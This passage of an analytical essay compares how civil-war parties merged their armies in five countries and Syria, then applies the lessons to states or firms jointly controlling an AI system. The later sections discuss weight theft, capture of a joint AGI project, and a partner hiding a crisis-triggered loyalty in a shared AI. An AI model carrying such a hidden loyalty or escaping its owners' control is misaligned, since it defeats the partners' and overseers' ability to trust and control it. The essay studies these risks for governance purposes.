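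Suppose control of Sudan is worth 100 and the RSF would lose 10 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. If it has a 40 percent chance of winning now, it can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting. Once the army has absorbed it, its chance falls to 10 percent and it can expect 10 − 10 = 0. The merger therefore reduces the RSF's bargaining power by 30. If its strength falls evenly, it loses 15 of that bargaining power a year over two years, or 3 a year over ten.

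To keep the RSF from fighting in any given year, the army must compensate it with offices and money worth at least what it loses that year, and must do so before the RSF gives up the next part of its strength. If the army can deliver at most 10 a year, the ten-year schedule is possible but the two-year schedule leads to war, even though the total compensation is 30 in both cases.

The slow schedule is harder for the army to accept because it would have to coexist with a second army for eight more years, and Hemedti might use that time to recruit instead of shrinking his force. If the army expected this, it had a reason to fight early. The example also leaves out Walter's objection to slow disarmament, which is that no payment along the way removes the danger of being defenceless at the end.

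The transfers of 1983 put the southern garrisons in a similar position. Once they had handed over their weapons and moved north, they could not have resisted later. In both cases, the next step towards a single army would have been hard to reverse, and the side that had to take it did not control what happened afterwards.

### Other explanations for the war of 2023

The generals had other sources of conflict besides the merger dispute. Analyst Mohamed Hereika told Radio Dabanga, in *Signing of Sudan’s Final Agreement postponed over SAF-RSF differences*, that the Framework Agreement exposed a hidden conflict between the two forces, which then intensified. *Escalation Pathways to the April War* (2025) also treats the failed bargaining as one stage in a longer process, in which the security forces fell out and mobilised after the 2021 coup, and attempts to calm them failed.

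Both sides also had a financial reason to fight. A contributor to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that a military-dominated commercial system controlled Sudan's surplus wealth, and that Burhan made his deal with the civilians to preserve it. If command of an armed force also brought control of businesses, a merger would determine who kept the income. A longer schedule would then only have postponed one side's loss of that income.

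Rift Valley Institute's *The Remains of the JPA* (2023) concludes that the Juba Peace Agreement, a 2020 deal with rebel groups, fuelled conflict in Darfur and eastern Sudan before April 2023. Hemedti's negotiators largely worked out its terms, and the groups that took part in the talks did not adequately represent the people it affected. The agreement helps explain why the country was already violent, but it explains less about why the army and the RSF turned on each other.

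The generals may also have used the merger to avoid giving up power. Both stood to lose from a handover to civilians, and Middle East Eye's *Sudan transition deal stalls again as military delays and holds onto power* reports accusations that the military was deliberately delaying the deal. If so, the generals would have found another obstacle even if they had agreed on the merger.

These explanations can all be partly true. The rivalry and the money explain why Burhan and Hemedti distrusted each other, but these had existed for years without open war between their forces. The timetable better explains why war broke out in April 2023, because the civilians' deadline required the army and the RSF to settle immediately a question they had been able to leave open since 2019. Before the war, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Security Infighting Drives Delays in Sudan* identified the merger's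 timeline as a sticking point and warned of fears that the forces would clash.

The evidence is weaker on whether a better timetable would have prevented the war. A commander would ask for ten years whether he feared becoming defenceless or never intended to give up his army. Hemedti's public support for a single army fits either motive.

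## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

Only one of the five cases, Sudan and South Sudan, returned to full-scale war between the former partners. But even in the other four, former enemies seldom ran an army together that they could use. In the table, "the losing side" means the party that would be worse off if the other gained sole control of the army.

| Country | Guarantor | Retained forces | Decision rule | Safety of the losing side | Ability to act | Outcome |
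|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | None, only British advisers | None after 1994 | President with a parliamentary majority | High: jobs, pensions, amnesty | Normal, but untested against groups it had absorbed | Transfer to one dominant side |
| Bosnia | NATO troops, then EU troops | Separate armies until 2006 | All three members of the presidency | High: vetoes and self-governing entities | Almost none in disputes between the three peoples | Deadlock |
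| Lebanon | Syria until 2005, biased towards its allies | Hezbollah's | Cabinet, with two-thirds needed for war and peace | Mixed: shares of office for each community, but few army places for one large militia | Can fight isolated militants but not Hezbollah | Deadlock |
| Burundi | None able to restrain the government by 2015 | None officially, but ex-rebels had their own network in the army | President alone | Low: guaranteed posts that the president could fill with loyalists | Considerable, including abroad | Gradual capture |
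| Sudan and South Sudan | None strong enough | Large, in most periods | Shared posts and boards, but separate chains of command | Low, unless it kept an army | Each force could act alone | Violent split, apart from the south's secession in 2011 |

### Four endings

South Africa's settlement transferred control to one dominant side, and the other side accepted this. The ANC had a secure majority but still needed the old government's soldiers and officials, whose jobs and pensions did not depend on their party staying in the cabinet.

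The armies of Burundi and South Africa both came under one party's control, but in Burundi the party captured the army gradually. The president commanded the army in both countries. In Burundi, however, the losing side relied mainly on an ethnic quota for protection, and the president could fill that quota with Tutsi loyal to him. Another difference is that South African voters could take away the ANC's majority, as they did in 2024.

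Deadlock occurred in Bosnia and Lebanon, where each community could stop the army from acting against it, through a formal veto in Bosnia and the risk of desertion in Lebanon. Both armies were hard to take over, but neither government could rely on its army in the disputes that most threatened the state. Bosnia could turn to foreign troops, but Lebanon had no comparable force when Hezbollah defied the cabinet in 2008.

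The violent splits in Sudan and South Sudan happened where soldiers still obeyed their wartime leaders and no outsider could punish an attack. In the 1983 and 2023 splits, one side was also about to lose the means to defend itself. A violent split can overlap with a takeover by one side, as in South Sudan, where the president captured his rival's guaranteed posts while fighting between their forces spread.

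### A guarantor or a protected loser

Walter argues that enemies need an outside guarantor while they disarm. This implies that Bosnia should have stayed at peace and Sudan should have been in danger, and both turned out that way. Lebanon fits less well, because its army stayed united after Syria's troops left. South Africa is the clearest exception, since its two main armies merged without any guarantor. Walter's argument may still explain part of this case, because the old army's officers ran most of the merged force and so never went through the defenceless period she describes.

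The presence of a guarantor also explains peace better than it explains shared control. Foreign troops helped prevent a war in Bosnia, but they did not make its three presidents agree on how to use the army. In Burundi, a stronger guarantor might have prevented the purges. But it would have had to punish the government for choosing the wrong Tutsi officers, which is harder to prove than an armed attack.

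Whether the losing side was safe matches the outcome in more of the cases. South Africa's old elite could lose an election and still be safe, and Bosnia's three peoples can each lose a vote without losing their self-government or their veto. The losing sides in Burundi and Sudan had much less protection. Lebanon is the exception, because its army turned away almost all the fighters of the largest Christian militia, yet the militia did not restart the war. This was probably because Syrian troops were in the country and the militia had little chance of winning.

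This explanation is hard to test because we can judge how well a promise protects the weaker side only after seeing whether the stronger side keeps it. Southern Sudan was well protected on paper in 1972, with a self-governing region and a referendum rule that the president later ignored. Strong parties also negotiate better protection. South Africa's officers received generous terms partly because they could have stopped the election, so their strength may have caused both the protection and the peaceful outcome.

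### Retained forces cut both ways

A side that keeps its own forces can deter betrayal. The southern Sudanese rebels kept an army after 2005, and the government let the south hold its promised referendum and secede. Hezbollah kept its exemption from disarmament for more than thirty years. The officers of Burundi's old army, by contrast, had given up their separate units, so they could not resist together when the purges began.

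The forces a party keeps to protect itself also make a split possible. In 2023 the Rapid Support Forces could fight Sudan's army because they had kept their own commanders, fighters and money. A party can also use its forces to coerce the government, as Hezbollah did in 2008. Forces that can protect a party from the state can usually threaten the state as well, so no agreement can let a party keep them for defense alone.

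The danger seems greatest when someone tries to take these forces away. Southern Sudan's army never faced this, because the south became independent first. Lebanon's government left Hezbollah's main arsenal alone for decades. Sudan's generals, however, went to war within days of missing a deadline to settle the terms of a merger. Bosnia abolished its separate armies peacefully, but by then thousands of foreign troops had been in the country for ten years. This suggests that a guarantor may matter most when a party gives up its own forces.

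South Sudan's 2013 war doesn't fit this pattern, since it began with a quarrel between two leaders, neither of whom faced a deadline to disarm. The location of each side's forces also matters. In 2005 the southern army mostly held its own territory, while in 2016 Machar's small force was in a capital that his rival controlled.

### What five cases cannot settle

Five countries chosen for their contrasts cannot show how often each ending occurs. The table also has as many conditions as countries, so a reader could find some condition to match almost any outcome. The conditions are also not independent. Foreign supervision, for example, makes Bosnia's vetoes less damaging.

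The verdict on a case can also depend on when researchers stop watching. All five countries were among the eleven in Licklider's project, but Sustainable Security dates its studies of Burundi and Sudan to 2000–2006 and 1972–1983 respectively. The Burundi study ended nine years before the coup attempt and the purges. A similar table drawn up in 2014 would probably have listed Burundi as a success.

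The table leaves out some important causes, such as that South Africa's two main armies had not fought a long war against each other, and that Bosnia's Serbs and Croats lost their foreign backers. A merged army may also contribute little to peace, as in Bosnia's first ten years after the war.

Melcher, in *Rethinking DDR*, is more hopeful about mergers. Drawing on Angola and Mozambique, Melcher argues that mergers work better when soldiers from both sides go through the same process and receive equal pay and equal chances of promotion. In Mozambique, the government's generals eventually agreed to recognise rebel generals as equals. Melcher also thinks that mutinies and coups tend to come from people who believe they have been forced into something they did not want, which fits the southern Sudanese troops who refused to move north in 1983.

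Equal treatment of the two sides does not explain why the five outcomes differed. In South Africa, the old army's soldiers kept their ranks automatically while guerrillas had to prove theirs, yet the transfer of power was peaceful. Burundi treated the two sides more equally, but its president still took control of the army. Equal treatment may keep soldiers from mutinying without stopping leaders from seizing control of the army.

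### Syria's agreement of March 2025

Syria is a more recent case for testing the three explanations. When rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) controlled the northeast, not the new government in Damascus. The United States had backed this Kurdish-led army against the Islamic State with more than $1 billion, according to The Washington Institute's *After the SDF*.

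On 10 March 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the northeast's civil and military institutions into the state by the end of the year. The state would also take over the region's border crossings, airport, and oil and gas fields. The eight short articles of the *Framework agreement signed by His Excellency President Ahmad Al-Sharaa* (2025) included a ceasefire and a guarantee of Kurdish rights. They did not guarantee shares of power or provide any means of enforcement, and no outside state signed them. Middle East Forum's *The SDF-Syrian Agreement* interprets the text as rejecting Iraq's practice of dividing posts by sect and ethnic group.

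The agreement also left open whether SDF fighters would join as units or as individuals, and who would command them. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), an account from Syria's state news agency, reports that the two sides were still arguing about this when the deadline arrived. Fighting broke out in Aleppo on 6 January 2026 and spread east across the Euphrates on 17 January. *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria* (Lister, 2026) estimates that the SDF then lost about 80 percent of its territory in 24 hours. The Arabs who made up 65 to 70 percent of its fighters went over to the government.

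The military terms changed twice that month:

- In early January the SDF rejected a proposal for three regional divisions and shared control of border crossings, Middle East Eye reported.
- On 18 January, after its collapse, it agreed that its members would join the army and police one by one after security checks. The text in The Syrian Observer's *Sharaa and Abdi Seal Ceasefire Deal to Integrate SDF into the* also gave the government full control of two provinces, the border crossings, and the oil and gas fields.
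- On 29 January the two sides agreed on four brigades of SDF fighters. Three would belong to a new division in Hasakah province and one, from the town of Kobani, to a division in Aleppo province.

The merger then went ahead. The commander of the SDF's core Kurdish militia became a deputy defence minister in March, and on 25 August Abdi announced that the SDF no longer existed as an independent force, according to The Straits Times' *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026). Al Abdo (2026) reported in *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria’s SDF dissolves* that the transition had gone more smoothly than many people expected. In early September former SDF units began handing over heavy weapons, and Shafaq News' *Syrian army moves away former SDF tanks* describes the army moving five tanks from the Qamishli area to Aleppo province.

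Part of the old force survives inside the new army. The Qamishli brigade still speaks Kurdish and uses the same weapons, according to Kurdpress' *We joined the Syrian army to defend our city and villages*. Its commander said that its task was to defend Qamishli but that the defence ministry could send it anywhere. In The Independent's *Syrian government and Kurdish-led SDF announce latest ceasefire*, a Damascus official had earlier said that fighters would join the brigades as "individuals", so the government may not regard these units as permanent.

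The place of the SDF's women fighters is still uncertain. A Kurdish official said in January that the Hasakah division would include them. After the SDF dissolved, the women's organisation said the interior ministry would instead take 800 of them into two battalions. The organisation had submitted nearly 1,500 other names and received no answer, according to VOA's *All-female Kurdish force in Syria to join Interior Ministry*. The government had not confirmed the 800 either.

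### Which explanation fits Syria

The United States brokered the talks but was not a guarantor in Walter's sense. Damascus had joined the coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025, so Washington no longer depended on the SDF. CSIS's *How Syria Can Succeed in Integrating the Kurds* cites reports that Syrian officials raised possible operations in SDF territory with American and Israeli officials and met no objections. The lack of a guarantor helps explain why the SDF would not disarm in 2025, but not why the merger succeeded in 2026, when the SDF still had no guarantor.

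Protection for the losing side helps more with the later stage. Sharaa issued a decree on 16 January that made Kurdish a national language and gave citizenship to all Syrian Kurds. Civil servants in the northeast also kept their jobs. These promises may have made it easier for Kurds to accept the SDF's dissolution, but the fighting still spread the day after the decree. The decree was weak protection because a president can withdraw it. Ilham Ahmed, a Kurdish official, objected that "a presidential decree is not a constitution" (Homsi 2026, *Syria government and Kurdish-led SDF agree to ceasefire and integration*). The constitution still did not include these rights in August, according to Aldroubi (2026), in *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*.

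The forces the SDF retained best explain why the terms changed. When the SDF looked strong, the government offered to let it join the army in whole divisions. After most of the SDF's fighters had defected, the government offered to take them only as individuals. It conceded brigades once government troops had reached the Kurdish-majority areas, where CSIS expected a long insurgency if they went further. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, the elimination cost was low in the Arab provinces and much higher in the Kurdish ones. The SDF's size on paper was a poor guide to its bargaining power because so many of its soldiers would not fight for it.

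The SDF's refusal of the better offer may have had other causes. CSIS thinks the SDF overestimated American support. Lister, whose account relies heavily on mediators and officials, says Abdi could not get his own movement to accept the compromises he had negotiated. American pressure on both sides may also have helped produce the final terms.

By late 2026 Syria most resembled South Africa, in that power had passed to one dominant side, though through military defeat rather than an election. The four brigades give the Kurds some protection as long as the brigades stay near home under Kurdish commanders. The government in Damascus could remove that protection by posting the brigades elsewhere, as Sudan's government tried to do with its southern troops in 1983, or by choosing the Kurdish commanders itself, much as Burundi's president did with Tutsi officers.

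## Rival states sharing one AI system: what the record implies

Syria's Kurdish-led forces gave up an army and kept four brigades. States that shared an AI system, by contrast, would keep their territory, their own armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. This should make sharing easier for them than for the two sides of a civil war. But an AI system is easier to steal than an army and can grow stronger much faster. There would also be no outside power able to force a great power to keep its word.

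### How an AI system differs from an army

A deserting officer takes only the soldiers who follow him, but someone who copies model weights takes the whole capability. The other owners may not notice, because they still have the model. Even if the thief returns the copy, nobody can be sure that no others exist.

Copying a model does less damage than desertion to the side left behind, because that side loses none of its own capability. What each side can do with the model then depends largely on its computing power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies of a model. Computers are therefore the closest equivalent of soldiers, and the partners can divide them.

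States that share an AI system keep their own armies, which raises the elimination cost, since a state that seized the system would still have to deal with its partners' forces. This protection would end once the system could defeat those forces or disable their weapons. The elimination cost could therefore stay high throughout the years in which the partners negotiated and built the system, and only then fall.

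A partner that foresaw this would have a reason to act early. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country falling behind in an AI race might attack the leader as its last chance to prevent permanent military supremacy. A member of a joint project could reason the same way if it expected to lose its influence. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were in a similar position in April 2023, though they knew roughly when a merger would weaken them. Nobody is likely to know in advance when an AI system will become decisive, so a worried partner might wait too long or attack over a false alarm.

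No guarantor could calm these fears. Britain and NATO were far stronger than the parties they supervised in Zimbabwe and Bosnia, but no outsider has that advantage over the United States or China. Most of the smaller members of an American-led project also rely on the United States for their defence, so if it broke the agreement, they would have to enforce the terms against their main protector.

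The balance between partners could also change much faster than it does when armies merge. Burundi took four years to cut its two forces down to one army of the planned size. In November 2026, a single American decision put a large part of China's planned computing power at risk by restricting its use of rented data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The effect of the new rules depends on how strictly officials enforce them.

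Better software could shift the balance even faster. Forethought describes a scenario in which American leaders believe that algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, but it thinks leaders are more likely to expect something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

A partner is harder to compensate for a fast loss of power than for a slow one. In the invented Sudan example, the army could give the RSF at most 10 a year to offset a loss of 30, so a peaceful merger needed at least three years. If an AI advance caused the same loss in six months, the stronger side could offset only 5 of the 30 in that time.

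### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published a proposal in January 2026 that is detailed enough to compare with the civil-war cases. Its name and much of its design come from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine states would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to improve the chances that China takes part. China could join later as an ordinary member.

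Members would pay for the project and share its profits, and one or more companies would build the AI under contract. Outside the project, members would have to stop training the most powerful models. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval, and would have to accept checks, to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations. A state outside the project that respected this limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive some equity, access to the AI, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would exclude all other states from trade in AI.

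Votes depend on equity, which the proposal divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, on sale in stages | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on what the AI's developers may train it to value, and deploying a model or releasing its weights. These need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

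Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in the other founding states, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

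### What the votes add up to

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States can make every ordinary decision alone. It can also block every major one, because everyone else together has at most 48 percent.

The founders' consent rule limits American power more effectively than the rule on votes. Major decisions need the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States needs the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders can block a decision. If the eight partners divide their 15 percent of the equity equally, four of them could block a decision with 7.5 percent.

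The two-thirds share of votes may not limit the United States at all, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote with it. The fewer shares that countries buy, the larger the American share of the votes becomes:

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it, because countries buy all 23 points on sale | 52 of 100, or 52% |
| All except the 23 points on sale | 52 of 77, or 67.5% |
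| Only the founders' equity | 52 of 67, or 77.6% |

If the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, the United States has two-thirds of the votes until other countries buy more than one of the 23 points. It would probably start with two-thirds, because those points go on sale in stages. If the 10 percent carries no votes, the United States keeps its two-thirds until countries have bought more than 11 points. It is plausible that the proposal gives the 10 percent no votes, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get a board seat, and a country that receives free equity has invested nothing.

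The position would change if countries eventually bought all the equity on sale and every share carried a vote. The nine founders would then hold 67 percent of the votes, barely more than the two-thirds required for a major decision. The other countries could block such a decision with the help of almost any one founder.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. The omission is probably an oversight, but under that wording the United States could begin with enough votes to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to remove the other safeguards.

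The rules for the weights create a different problem. Six of the eight partners could decrypt the model without the United States, but the voting rule would forbid them to release it, because they could never reach two-thirds of the votes. If they released it anyway, the United States could not get the consent it needed to act against them, because enforcing the treaty is also a major decision and six founders would be opposed. If the United States broke the treaty, it could block any vote to enforce it, so the treaty has no guarantor inside the project either.

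### Dominance, capture, deadlock and split

The project's founders are allies, while the parties in the civil-war cases had been killing one another. This should make the project safer than a merger of enemies, but it also means its success would prove less about rivals. Krebs and Licklider argue that parties merge their forces when their politics already allow it. If nine friendly states ran an AI project peacefully, their friendship might be the reason, and the same rules might not work for the United States and China.

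American control of ordinary decisions makes dominance by one side the most likely of the four endings. South Africa's old elite accepted dominance by the African National Congress because their jobs, pensions and freedom did not depend on winning votes. America's partners would keep their governments, their armies and a share of the profits, but they would stop training their own frontier models, which is a form of disarmament. The United States would stop too, but it would host half of the project's computers, and all three companies that Forethought names as possible contractors are American. The American majority would also last as long as the treaty, whereas South African voters could end the ruling party's majority at an election.

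That might not be very long, because the treaty is interim and the members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. It had promised to renegotiate, and in 1973 it accepted a cap of 40 percent.

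But the United States could not have used the satellites it shared with its partners to conquer them, nor could they have used the satellites to resist it. Negotiating after AGI would be much more dangerous for the weaker side. Johnson found that temporary shares of power usually fail because one side gives up its forces before it has a permanent guarantee. The partners would face the same problem if they had stopped training their own models and the United States no longer needed their help. A permanent agreement before AGI would protect them better, but it would mean fixing rules for a technology that nobody yet understands.

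Capture could happen through decisions that never reach a major vote. In Burundi, the president took control of the army through appointments and a private chain of command, while the army still met its agreed ethnic shares. The proposal requires wide consent for choosing the company, but it does not list appointing the project's managers and security officers as a major decision. The definition of deploying a model would also matter. An AI that only the project's own staff could use might still write better AI programs or search rivals' computers for weaknesses. If American officials could order such work by simple majority, the allies might keep their veto over public release while losing control of the system. Forethought does want to forbid training the AI to be loyal to one country or person, a safeguard that no civil-war agreement could apply to soldiers.

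Disagreements among the founders could end in deadlock, since any four can block the deployment of a model. If each founder can use the shut-down switches alone, one of them could stop the whole project. A founder might threaten to shut down the AI over a trade dispute, just as Bosnian politicians have used their vetoes to protect their own ministers.

Bosnia's deadlocks mostly left things as they were. In an AI project, a deadlock over deployment would pause it, which might be useful if the members had no serious competitor. Otherwise, they would fall behind and their joint rules would matter less. A deadlock over enforcement would let whoever had broken the rules continue.

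Intelsat had a partial remedy. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Forethought's AI proposal has no such rule. A 60-day delay might be far too long if an AI system were improving quickly, or too short to test whether it was safe.

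Dividing the weights among the founders is the proposal's best protection against a split. In Bosnia, mixed brigades make it awkward to form a breakaway force. Encryption could protect better than that, because a founder that left with its part of the weights could not run the system, and even five founders that left together could not run it.

Six countries could still leave with the complete model. If those six hosted most of the partners' half of the computers, the split would produce two blocs with the same model and similar computing power. Because neither could easily eliminate the other, the threat of leaving might restrain the United States, but it could also start the race that the project was meant to prevent.

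Forethought suggests that the allies could also build a rival AI project or refuse to supply chips and chipmaking equipment, and it even mentions strikes on data centres. Like the army that southern Sudan kept after 2005, the threat of such actions might make the stronger side keep its promises. The threat would weaken if the United States stockpiled chips or used AI to replace foreign suppliers, and the allies might then feel pressure to act while they still could.

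China could remain a danger to the project even if the founders never quarrelled. Peace agreements often leave out a rebel group that goes on fighting, and an AI treaty could leave out the main rival. China might buy all 23 points of equity on sale and still need others' help to block a major decision. Its main protection would be profits and promises, which are unlikely to satisfy a country that fears American dominance.

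### Who holds the data centres

The country that hosts the data centres may be able to ignore the votes. Forethought included the switches and the encryption in case the United States seized the data centres on its soil once the project had built AGI. The switches fail if the host finds a way to disable them. The encrypted parts of the model are safe while they stay in nine countries, but running the model requires combining them. Unless the hardware prevents copying, the host could then take a complete copy and no longer need the other founders' consent.

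The computers on allied territory would be a better safeguard, because the United States would have to cross a border to seize them. But President Trump said at a press conference on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A future government could change this policy, but for now the plan to keep half the computers outside the United States looks hard to carry out.

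### A joint laboratory for the United States and China

In April 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with funding from both governments. The merged laboratory would have to be the best in the world, with the highest pay and the most computers. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

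Goldstein and Salib's proposal starts from the fact that two countries can use the same model at once. If the leader always shared its latest model, the other side could catch up at once, and neither would gain a decisive lead. But a promise to share would not be credible, because each country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. They therefore want both countries to build their best model in the same place, where each country's researchers would learn whatever the other's knew.

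Once the laboratory had finished a model, each government could use its own version without asking the other, so this would not be shared control in the strict sense. It would be closer to a balance of power between two equal armies, and the civil-war record gives some reasons to prefer that. Each side would remain very hard to eliminate, and neither would have to trust the other's soldiers or accept its votes. If the arrangement broke up, both sides would still have the latest model.

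The drawback is that neither government could stop the other from using the AI to build weapons or suppress its own citizens. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory could at least develop new models more carefully than two competitors would. To do so, the partners would have to make decisions together, such as when to delay a new model for safety tests, and the proposal includes no rule for making them. If both had to agree, either could hold up the work, as any member of Bosnia's presidency can. If the laboratory then fell behind, both would have a reason to leave it.

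In Sudan, both armies kept separate forces, and their Joint Integrated Units stayed short of troops. The United States and China could similarly send good researchers to the shared laboratory and keep the best ones at home. Goldstein and Salib answer that both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory. A rival project of the same size would then be hard to hide, but one that needed much less computing power because of a secret improvement in algorithms might not be.

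The equal split of computers may be the hardest term to agree on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China is probably "many years behind" in chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). If he is right, the United States would have to give or sell China a great many chips to make the two sides equal, and China would keep them if the laboratory failed. This reverses the usual danger in a merger of armies, because the stronger side would have to give something up first.

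### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China are discussing much smaller steps. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a new dialogue would meet by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

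In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. By Bessent's account, they agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

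These promises are vaguer than the March 2025 agreement between Syria's government and the Kurdish-led forces, which had a written text and a deadline. They also require less of the two countries. Neither has agreed to give up a computer or a model, so neither has to worry yet about disarming first. The alert channel could still be useful, because a government that learns of an accident quickly is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

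The understanding depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor might not feel bound by what he said.

Meanwhile both countries have kept their means of putting pressure on each other. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures but on 24 November extended a pause in its restrictions on exports of gallium and other critical minerals. In early December the two governments were arguing over an American warning about the risks of doing business in China, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported. Trump and Xi still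 expected to meet again that month in Miami.

### Whether AI could keep an agreement that people would break

The best reason to expect shared AI to work better than shared armies is that the AI itself might help keep the agreement. Civil-war settlements fail largely because nobody can bind a future government or general. A shared AI might be able to carry out a promise even after the people who made that promise have changed their minds.

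AI could help check compliance. States dislike foreign inspectors partly because inspectors learn secrets. An AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether the host had broken the rules, and the host could then erase the inspector's memory. It could also watch thousands of machines continuously, which would matter if the balance of power could change within months.

The owners of a shared AI might also train it to refuse any major order that lacked the agreed consent. Nimeiri divided southern Sudan in 1983 without such consent. Lebanon's commanders could only guess whether their soldiers would fight Hezbollah, but the owners of an AI could test in advance which orders it would refuse.

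In Fearon and Laitin's model, a credible promise to spare the loser is enough to make some bargain better than war for both sides. An AI that reliably refused to help destroy the loser could therefore make sharing possible, even if it could not stop one side from taking over the government.

All this assumes that every party can tell what the AI will do, including in situations that have never occurred. A partner whose engineers did most of the training might have hidden a loyalty in the AI that would appear only in a crisis. The parties would also need to know that nobody had replaced or retrained the system they tested, or built a stronger one elsewhere. An AI inspector might help with these checks, but the parties would have to trust the inspector before the shared system became decisive, because afterwards one side might no longer care what the inspector found.

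The terms would also have to be precise. An AI could count computers or check who had decrypted the weights, but Burundi's kind of violation would be much harder for it to judge. Counting posts would have revealed nothing wrong there. An inspector would have had to judge the president's motives, which requires political authority that the parties might never agree to give a machine.

The parties would also have to decide whether they could change the AI's instructions. If a vote could change them, a state with enough votes, or enough control over the data centres, could remove its partners' protection. Making the instructions permanent would leave the parties unable to correct mistakes in the original agreement. Forethought wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but a weaker partner gets little security from a promise that a later majority can cancel.

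Governments may not want an AI that could overrule them. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An AI inspector that only reported violations would be compatible with human control. But people would then have to decide whether to punish a violation, and a great power that had broken the agreement could still expect its partners to hesitate.

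## Rival firms sharing one AI system: what the record implies

Two American companies that share an AI system operate under a state that can enforce their contract. A court can order a company to hand over money or property, and no company has an army to resist with. Former enemies who merge their armies usually have no one to enforce their agreement, unless foreign troops do it, as in Bosnia. Likewise, nobody could force the United States to comply if it broke an agreement to share an AI system.

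### When the state can enforce the deal

Because courts enforce contracts, a firm can close its own research programme in return for a share of a joint one, and sue if its partner then shuts it out. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, either owner of a 50–50 joint venture company can also ask a court to dissolve it if the two can't agree to continue. That option doesn't exist for a state such as Bosnia when its leaders fail to agree.

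Courts mostly act after a breach, and a lawsuit can take years. By then a partner might have copied the model weights and built a much stronger system. Damages are also a weak threat against a firm that expects to gain far more from sole control than any judgment could cost it.

The state may also stop being a neutral guarantor. A government that depends on one company's AI for its defence may hesitate to punish that company, much as Syria favoured its own allies when it supervised the disarmament of Lebanon's militias. AI governance researchers Davidson and Hadshar expect AGI projects to work closely with the American government however many there are, and more closely if there is only one project, since there is only one president to deal with. If the company's leaders and the government become a single group, the weaker partner would be asking a court to rule against the people who control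 the enforcement of its rulings.

The AI system might become stronger than the state. A company with a decisive AI capability could then ignore a court order, because the police and the army could not enforce it. The weaker partner would lose the state's protection when it most needed it. Until then, firms can agree on shared control more safely than former enemies can, because the state can enforce their agreement, but no one knows when that period will end.

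### How joint ventures between competitors end

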